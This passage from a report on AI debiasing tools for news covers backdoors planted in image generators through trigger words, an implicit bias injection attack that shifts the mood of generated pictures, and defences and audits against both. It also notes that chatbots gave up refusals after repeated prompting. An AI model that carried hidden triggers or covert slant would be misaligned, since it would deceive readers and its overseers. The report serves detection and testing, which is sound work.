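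A tester who tried single words might have found the "professor" backdoor, because prompts with that word but not the other trigger word produced a woman 59.7% of the time, up from 14.7%. Einstein's top hat would have been much harder to find this way, because his name alone raised the share of images with a top hat only from 7.8% to 13.4%.

Naseh and colleagues tried two defences. In the first, they assumed that the defender already knew the two words, and used a program to sort the model's internal representations of prompts into two groups. With the backdoor that affected doctors' skin colour, 70.2% of the prompts containing both words fell into one group, compared with 58.7% in the ordinary model, which is a weak signal even for a defender who knows the words. In the second, they trained the altered model further on 5,000 to 50,000 clean examples. The planted details became less common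 but still appeared more often than in a clean model.

In *AutoDebias*, Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025) built a stronger defence and tested it on 17 backdoors of this kind. An AI model examines several pictures from the same prompt, lists details that appear suspiciously often and suggests alternatives, such as a surgical cap for a doctor who always wears a bandana. The system then retrains the image generator towards those alternatives. It detected planted details with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 31.1% for OpenBias, an older detector that wasn't designed for details such as hairstyles.

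Retraining cut the average rate of planted details from 86–90% to 12–20%, depending on which of three AI models judged the pictures. Cai and colleagues call the remaining rates "negligible", but an unrequested fedora still appeared in at least 40% of the pictures in its category. For the racial backdoor, one judge found the planted detail in 6.7% of the pictures after retraining and another found it in 43.3%, so a vendor could make the defence look much better by choosing a favourable judge.

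Detection would probably be harder in practice, because the test used pictures that people had selected for clearly showing the planted detail. The system also flags a detail only if it appears at least 60 percentage points more often than expected. If a defender expected the ordinary model's rates in the table above, only the backdoor for doctors would exceed this limit. Repeating one fixed prompt would help, since the planted details appeared in about 94% of pictures on average when this was done.

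A newspaper that rents a tool over the internet usually can't retrain it or inspect its inner workings. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for such cases that needs only prompts and finished pictures. It compares what the prompt mentions with what the picture shows, and notes anything missing or unexpected. It then generates more pictures from altered prompts and checks whether the mismatch persists. This second step cut the share of harmless prompts that raised a false alarm from 93% to 15%.

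The detector had an average F1 score of 89%, but half of the prompts in the test contained a trigger. If only one prompt in 1,000 did, a newsroom would get about 150 false alarms for every real one. Li and colleagues also used an old version of Stable Diffusion and different backdoors, such as ones that swapped a dog for a cat. Their detector might find a red tie, which is a distinct object, but it would probably have more trouble with a slightly sadder face.

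### A mood added to every picture

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, attacked image generators without using trigger words. An image generator first turns a prompt into numbers that represent its meaning. The attack adds a bias direction, a set of numbers that represents a mood such as sadness, and adjusts it to suit each prompt. The user's prompt stays the same, and the attacker doesn't have to retrain the generator. Pryzant and colleagues' word editor also adds a learned direction to its internal numbers, but uses it to remove slant.

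An AI judge rated 80.2% of the altered pictures as more negative than the originals. In pairs of unaltered pictures, it rated the second as more negative 14.4% of the time. The same attack also worked for making the mood more positive, and on pictures of animals and landscapes.

The added mood is hard to notice because it takes a different form in each picture. One person frowns, another slumps, and a third stands in gloomier surroundings, so a tester can't look for a single detail such as a red tie. Huang and colleagues showed 24 people pairs of altered and unaltered pictures and asked which one was more likely to contain a planted bias. The participants chose the altered picture 35.8% of the time and the unaltered one 35.7% of the time, and were unsure the rest of the time. But when asked which picture was more negative, they chose the altered one 67.3% of the time and the unaltered one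 only 8.9%. They could see the difference in mood but didn't take it for tampering. A tester should therefore ask people about the mood and use statistics to check their answers for a pattern.

Two existing debiasing methods barely helped. One removes the directions of particular biased words, and the other changes the marker at the end of the prompt. With these methods, the judge rated 78.2% and 79.6% of pictures as more negative, almost the same share as without any defence. Huang and colleagues explain that such word-level corrections miss a bias that affects the whole sentence. The second method also made the pictures match their prompts much less closely.

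Most of the experiments were about moods, not party politics, but a picture's mood could also be used to favor a party. *Visual Polarization Measurement* found that news outlets tend to prefer smiling pictures of politicians on their own side. The operator of an image tool could similarly make pictures of only one party gloomier.

A tester can look for slant with pairs of prompts that differ only in the side they mention, such as "a Republican senator meeting voters" and "a Democratic senator meeting voters". People rate the mood of the pictures without seeing the prompts. If 10% of one party's pictures look gloomy and 30% of the other's do, about 60 pictures per party give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The model may have learned such a difference from ordinary news photographs, so it doesn't prove an attack, but readers would see the same slant either way. To find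 the cause, the tester can run the same prompts through the original developer's copy of the model.

Huang and colleagues also warn that a provider could send altered pictures only to certain users and normal ones to everyone else, so the tester should repeat the test from ordinary accounts in several places. Pictures uploaded for editing need checks too. In *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification*, Sun, Rajan and colleagues (2026) found that faint cues in a picture can influence how commercial image editors fill in details the user left open.

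### When the distressing picture is the accurate one

A tool that treats strong emotion as a sign of slant will sometimes remove true information. Bernard and colleagues raise this problem using the example of human rights abuse. They acknowledge that truthful information can be "inherently evocative" and that their own method could make news "less truthful", but they did not test this.

Suppose an article reports that guards beat prisoners, and shows a photograph of a man with a bruised face. The tool replaces that photograph with one of prisoners sitting quietly in a cell. The new photograph is genuine and the article's words are the same, but readers may now think that the injuries were minor or that the accusation is doubtful. They may also assume it shows the prisoners in the story, when it could come from another prison or year. The tool has also removed evidence, because a doctor could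 have compared the bruises with the man's account. If the tool instead generated a picture of the same man looking calm and uninjured, it would be fabricating evidence.

Scoring images by the websites that publish them makes such mistakes more likely. If mostly left-leaning outlets publish photographs of abuse by a certain government, the scorer will learn to rate these photographs as left-leaning, and the tool will look for images it rates as more neutral. The photographs may be accurate, and the outlets that ignored the abuse may be the slanted ones.

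There are good reasons not to print every distressing picture. A genuine picture can mislead if it isn't typical, such as a close-up of the one person who threw a brick at a march of 500. Some readers don't want to see graphic injuries, and victims may not want the public to see them suffering. But none of these problems is a reason to use a picture of different people who look calm. A newspaper can print a wide shot of the same march, and it can put graphic injuries behind a warning that readers can click through. To protect victims, it can ask for their consent, hide their faces or print no picture.

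Bernard and colleagues point out that a calmer picture also doesn't supply missing context. If a newspaper shows victims on only one side of a war, its coverage is still one-sided after the tool replaces them with calmer people. Readers would learn more from also seeing victims on the other side.

A tester can check for this failure by including truthful, distressing pictures from both sides of several conflicts and counting how often the tool correctly leaves them alone. For each picture the tool replaces, one group of readers sees the article with the original and another sees it with the replacement. Both groups then answer questions about what happened, who did it and how badly people were hurt, and the tester compares their answers with the established facts. If the readers who saw the replacement underestimate the injuries, the edit has failed, even if it scores as neutral. Telling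 readers that a tool changed the picture would not fully solve the problem, because they still wouldn't know what the original showed.

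## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

If the article about the beaten prisoners links to the original photograph, a reader can see the bruises the tool removed. But many readers won't click, and those who do can't tell whether the tool treats the other side's pictures the same way. So a buyer has to combine several safeguards and decide who is responsible for each.

In the table, "tested" means that somebody has measured the safeguard in an experiment or audit, though rarely on a finished debiasing tool.

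| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Who applies it | Cost | What it misses | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest necessary edits | Needless rewriting | Builder | More slant stays in | Facts the writer left out | As an instruction; fixed limits only proposed |
| Check that facts survive | Changed or missing facts | Builder, newsroom | False alarms | False claims in the original | By editors; automatic blocking only proposed |
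| Refusal when unsure | Bad edits of difficult texts | Builder | Fewer edited texts | Errors the tool is sure about | Only proposed for editing |
| Second scorer | A wrong neutral point | Buyer or auditor | More false alarms | Errors both scorers share | Partly |
| Original one click away | Changes that readers can't see | Publisher | Space on the page | Readers who don't click | Once, together with a disclosure |
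| Published instructions | Slanted instructions | Operator | Loss of secrecy | Slant from training | In one audit |
| Human review | Errors visible in a single text | Publisher | Editors' time | Small shifts across many texts | Yes, with mixed results |
| Both sides shown | One neutral point for everybody | Operator | Longer texts | Mistakes both sides share | For chatbot answers |
| Openly biased versions | Undeserved belief in neutrality | Operator, reader | Risk of echo chambers | Readers who want only their own side | Only in interviews |

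### Limits inside the tool

Telling a model to change as little as possible is a weak limit on its edits. It helped GPT-4 only a little in *Seeing Like an AI*, and the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested shifted texts' positions despite instructions to preserve the user's meaning. A separate program can enforce a limit more reliably by comparing each finished edit with the original. It might reject any edit that changes more than 15% of the words or alters a name, number or quotation. A word limit isn't enough by itself, because adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

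Quotations need this protection. Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, had LLMs rewrite political news in a neutral or extreme tone, with balanced or one-sided framing. Some rewrites left out quotations, though the researchers hadn't asked for this. A simple program would detect a missing quotation, but not that "chosen to accept refugees" hides the government's surprise, so a person still has to compare the meaning. Comparing an edit with its original also can't show that the original was false.

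A tool can leave a text unchanged and send it to an editor when the right edit is uncertain. For instance, it could edit each text five times and withhold the edits if the versions conflict on a fact or differ widely in position. This would not catch an error that the tool makes every time.

A tool that refuses an edit also has to keep refusing when the user tries again. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports a test of seven chatbots on two political quizzes. Most answered every question after a little more prompting, and only Google's Gemini consistently refused. A columnist who wants a particular edit will also try again, so the tool should keep a refused text locked until an editor releases it. The tester should also count refusals for each party, because a tool that refuses mostly on one party's articles would leave that party's loaded words in the newspaper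 and remove the other's.

A second scorer can catch edits that the first one misses, but it also adds false alarms. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 edits push a text too far towards one side. A scorer that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the good edits would stop 64 bad edits and 92 good ones. If the newsroom adds an equally accurate scorer whose mistakes are independent of the first's, and stops every edit that either one flags, it would stop about 77 bad edits and 175 good ones. It would have to look at 83 more good edits to find 13 more bad ones. If the second scorer makes the same mistakes as the first, it won't catch any more bad edits.

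Using several models doesn't guarantee independent scores. The five classifiers that Tsirtsis and colleagues combined were built on different language models, but all learned from the same human-labelled texts, so an error in those labels would affect all five. A buyer should look for a second scorer with different training texts and different human raters, preferably from someone other than the vendor.

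### Correcting generated pictures

*Ethical-Lens* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that corrects the output of open image generators without altering the generators. A language model first revises the user's request to reduce harmful content and bias. After the generator makes a picture, a classifier inspects it, and the system can mask part of it, change people's appearance or generate a new picture. The biases it targets are stereotypes of gender, race and age, not slant towards a political party.

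The researchers scored the results with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, and with HEIM, a separate set of tests for image generators. The table shows how unevenly the open generator Stable Diffusion XL represented different groups before and after correction. Lower scores are better.

| Imbalance in | GPT-4V | HEIM |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.840 → 0.196 | 0.633 → 0.255 |
| Race | 0.858 → 0.406 | 0.788 → 0.594 |
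| Age | 0.940 → 0.571 | 0.757 → 0.590 |

Both evaluation methods show that the system helps, but they differ on how much. Racial imbalance fell by 53% according to GPT-4V and by 25% according to HEIM, so a vendor could claim twice the improvement by reporting only the first figure. The corrected pictures also scored about 5% lower on a standard measure of how well they matched the requests, and the system blocked 3.7% of requests. These generators are now old, but the same approach would work with newer ones.

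Correcting a stereotype can introduce a factual error. Gemini once generated historically inaccurate pictures of Nazis and the US Founding Fathers. According to Brookings, this may have happened because Gemini's makers overcorrected for racial bias. More variety is reasonable in a picture of "a doctor" but not of particular people at a particular event.

Users can catch such errors only if they know that the system has intervened. A newspaper's image tool should therefore show the revised request next to the original, list what it changed in the picture, and let the user reject the correction. Otherwise a picture editor may think that the generator produces balanced images on its own, when the balance comes from a rule that somebody wrote and might have got wrong.

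### Showing readers what changed

The experiment by Khatiwada and colleagues comes closest to testing a link to the original. They had 180 Americans each read and rate a rewritten article, then told them that an LLM had modified it and showed them the original. Participants then rated the article modestly more trustworthy, and no less fair or credible. This is encouraging, since AI labels alone lowered trust or made no difference in several earlier experiments.

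But the participants received the disclosure and the original together, so either could have caused the improvement. They had also rated the article once already, and nobody had to click to see the original. Higher trust isn't always the right result, because a reader who discovers that the rewrite left out a quotation should trust it less.

Publishers can also explain each edit, as UnBias-Plus does, but an explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 people to classify news articles as left, centre or right. Participants then saw GPT-4's classification with a brief or detailed explanation and could change their answer. Their confidence rose whether or not GPT-4's classification matched the rating of the article's publisher. The odds of switching were about three times as high with a detailed explanation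 as with a brief one.

GPT-4 can disagree with the publisher's rating and still be right, because a left-leaning outlet can publish a neutral article. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat longer explanations as a safeguard on their own. A page could show the changed words first and let the reader form an opinion before opening the explanation. Nobody has tested whether this order would reduce the effect.

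### Published instructions and human review

Outsiders could trace the slant in Grok's explanations to a single guideline because xAI had published the instructions. An operator that publishes its instructions gives up some secrecy and may help people who want to trick the tool. The instructions also don't reveal slant that comes from the model's training, the bias scorer or the choice of articles to edit.

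An operator could also publish one set of instructions and use another. Tsirtsis and colleagues would have missed this, because they didn't test the live button on X. For a stricter check, an operator would need to publish the model version, the settings and the date of every change, so that outsiders could compare their own results with the live tool's.

The results of human review depend heavily on who does it and how. The British writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues seldom corrected the AI's paragraphs, while the news editors who used Schlicht and colleagues' checklist found changed facts in most of the conversational models' edits. The editors were professionals with a different task, so the checklist may not explain the whole difference. But a reviewer who has to compare each fact with the original can't approve a text just because it reads well.

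Reviewing 200 AI-edited articles a day at five minutes each would take nearly 17 hours, the work of more than two full-time editors. A newspaper could instead review everything about elections, crime and war, and a random sample of the rest. Even a careful reviewer will miss small shifts in single texts, so the newspaper also needs statistics on many edits.

### More than one version

A debiasing tool can leave an article unchanged and add the strongest argument from each side, which avoids imposing one idea of neutrality on every reader. In the PARETO experiment, people on both sides gave balanced chatbot answers high approval, but nobody has tested adding arguments to edited news this way. The additions would make articles longer, and someone would still have to check the facts and decide which disputes have two reasonable sides.

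*Biased by Design* (Zavolokina, Sprenkamp and colleagues, 2025) proposes being open about an AI's bias and using it to make readers think. The researchers' tool, Apollolytics, is a browser extension that sends a news article to GPT-4, highlights passages that may use propaganda techniques, and explains why. An AI with a political leaning might flag statements from the opposing side more often. The researchers suggest telling readers this and letting them choose an AI that leans left or right. Alternatively, the system could identify a reader's politics and supply explanations that match those views, oppose them, or fall between the two sides.

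The researchers suggest that both kinds of explanation could be useful. A reader who agrees with the tool may accept its criticism of an article more readily, while one who disagrees may reconsider their own opinion or stop using the tool. The researchers expect a middle course to work best but acknowledge that they have no experimental evidence for where it lies.

Researchers interviewed 20 people living in Germany, who had read one article without the Apollolytics tool and another with it. Most had not noticed any political bias in the tool's explanations. Two participants suggested they might have missed it because the explanations matched their own views. When the interviewers raised the subject, participants agreed the tool had a noticeable "western" bias. The interviewers may have influenced this answer, but it suggests people need help to see a slant they share.

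No participant wanted a version that showed only opposing views. Most said they would stop using such a tool at once or would consider the tool itself propaganda. One said, "If it's very different, I would become suspicious." Most preferred explanations that were neutral or matched their own views, though some who followed the news closely wanted to switch occasionally to explanations from the other side, to test their opinions or prepare for arguments.

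Zavolokina and colleagues make three recommendations: point out the tool's biases, let readers choose a viewpoint but start with a neutral one, and introduce other perspectives gradually. They suggest matching readers' views before introducing others, to build trust. Matching could backfire, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted a chatbot more when it approved of their behaviour. It also conflicts with the neutral starting point unless readers know the tool is adapting to them.

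The interviews can't show whether openly biased AI improves anyone's thinking, because participants used only the ordinary version and had to imagine the others. A newspaper could reasonably start with a trial that offers two clearly labelled critiques of the same article, one from each side, and tests whether readers spot more omissions than they do with a single neutral version.

### What the rules require

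The US federal government has neutrality rules for the AI it buys. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets two principles for LLMs. Under "truth-seeking", they must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

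The second principle therefore allows an openly biased tool like the one Zavolokina and colleagues propose. It is less clear how the principle applies to accidental slant, such as the shifts Tsirtsis and colleagues measured, because nobody encoded those on purpose.

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought directs the White House budget office, and the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* describes this memo as an instruction to vendors to measure and disclose political bias. Its minimum requirements are weaker. Agencies must ask vendors for four things:

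- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, system or data
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

An agency may request the items on a second list if it decides it needs them. These include the results of bias tests, the methods behind them and the model's hidden instructions. A vendor could therefore win a contract without showing how its tool treats each party. For image generators, agencies need to follow the guidance only "where practicable".

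Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. The US Department of Energy (2026) set out the two principles in a letter that May. Contracts should allow an agency to dismiss a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It covers only what agencies buy, so it doesn't protect a newspaper or its readers.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires openness about the use of AI but not neutrality. A company that provides an AI tool must mark the tool's output in a form that software can detect. Tools already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply.

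"Standard editing" and changes that don't substantially alter a text are exempt. In its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission applies this exemption to grammar correction and light polishing, but not to rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning. Replacing "exposed" with "described" changes what a headline claims, so most debiasing tools probably fall outside the exemption. The Commission leaves this to be judged case by case.

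The marking rule also exempts very short outputs, such as single words, and systems that merely select existing content. The first exemption may cover a tool that only suggests replacement words. Under the second, a tool that replaces the picture of the beaten prisoner with a calm one from an archive could be exempt, although the new picture may mislead readers more than any change of wording.

Organizations that use AI have separate duties. A newspaper, for example, must tell readers when AI has generated or manipulated a text on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must include fact-checking. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system isn't enough.

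A substantive AI edit after the editor's approval cancels this exemption. A newspaper that runs its debiasing tool after approval, just before publication, must therefore label the article. If it runs the tool first and an editor then reviews the result properly, it needs no label, and readers may never learn that AI changed the text. Realistic AI-generated or AI-altered pictures of existing people or events that could pass as genuine need a label even if an editor approves them.

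Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice in June, which gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply.

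None of these duties prevents a tool from favouring one side. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that slanting users' texts is a problem but remains legal in the EU. They find it unclear whether the AI Act requires model developers to test for such slant, and they think biased edits are unlikely to count as a "systemic risk", which would bring stricter duties.

### Could a neutrality requirement mislead people?

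There is a good case for requiring neutrality, at least from tools that a government buys. Agencies serve people of every party with public money, so they shouldn't use software that secretly favours one of them. They can also demand instructions and test results that a small newspaper would never get. No system can be perfectly neutral, but an agency doesn't need a perfect definition of neutrality to reject a tool that softens one side's letters three times as much as the other's.

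People may mistake compliance for proof that a tool is unbiased. A vendor with a federal contract could advertise that its tool "meets government standards for unbiased AI", even if the agency had only collected the four minimum items. Nobody has tested how readers respond to such a claim. But in the experiment by Hoq and colleagues, even reversed bias ratings made headlines seem more accurate, so an official endorsement could well raise trust in a tool that doesn't deserve it.

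Vendors could also choose whichever test gives a result that suits the customer. Brookings found that the industry has no shared benchmark for political bias, and it criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for revealing too little about their own tests. When Brookings compared chatbots on two political quizzes, Grok had moved to the right on one but was classed as an "establishment liberal" on the other. Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's social network Truth Social, cited conservative sources but gave left-leaning answers on both quizzes.

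A government could also use the requirement to change what counts as neutral. Brookings objects that the executive order's broad definition of ideological bias includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If vendors remove these subjects to keep their contracts, a tool might soften a well-documented account of discrimination and present the result as neutral. A later government could do the same with concepts that conservatives use. In either case, official approval would make the slant harder for readers to question.

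These objections apply more to a seal of approval than to compulsory testing. Governments could require vendors to publish the shift on each topic, the rate of factual errors, and the model version and date of the test, without letting them call the product unbiased. A buyer who reads "Moved letters about the shelter 0.05 towards closure" knows what to watch for. Most readers would probably never look at these figures, but journalists and competitors could check them.

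### An acceptance checklist

A buyer should set the limits for release before seeing any results, so that nobody can relax them afterwards. The numbers below are suggestions, and two of them depend on the sample size.

To check factual accuracy, editors review 300 randomly chosen edits. If a tool made serious errors in 1% of its edits, a sample of this size would contain none only about 5% of the time, so finding none is good evidence that the true rate is below 1%.

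For directional edit bias, the whole 95% confidence interval should lie within 0.03 of zero on the 0-to-1 scale. This prevents a vendor from passing by testing too few texts to find a problem. If shifts have a standard deviation of 0.1, testing 200 letters gives an interval of about 0.014 on either side of the average, and a fair tool will usually pass. With 20 letters, the interval would be more than 0.04 on either side, so even a fair tool would fail.

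| Item | Test | Stop release if | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Editors compare 300 random edits with the originals | Any edit invents, reverses or drops an important fact | After every change to the model or instructions |
| Direction | People rate 200 letters per topic, half from each side, before and after editing | The interval for the average shift goes beyond 0.03 in either direction on any topic | After every change, and before elections |
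| Accurate but harsh content | Run texts and pictures whose harsh content is true | The tool softens one without sending it to an editor | After every change, and when a new conflict begins |
| False claims | Run known falsehoods in loaded language | The tool returns a calm version with no warning that the claim is unchecked | After every change |
| Pictures | People from both sides rate replacements and pictures from matched prompts | The pictures favour one side by more than chance would explain | After a change to the archive, scorer or generator |
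| Bias scorer | Compare its zero point with ratings by people from both sides | The two differ by more than 0.05 | Every six months |
| Readers | Show balanced and slanted edits with the planned label | Readers tell them apart less well than without the label | When the label's wording changes |
| Openness | An outsider opens 50 originals and reruns the published instructions | An original is missing, or the live tool has a different slant | Every month, without notice |
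| Final approval | Trace 50 published articles back to the editor's approval | AI made an unlabelled substantive change after approval | Every three months |
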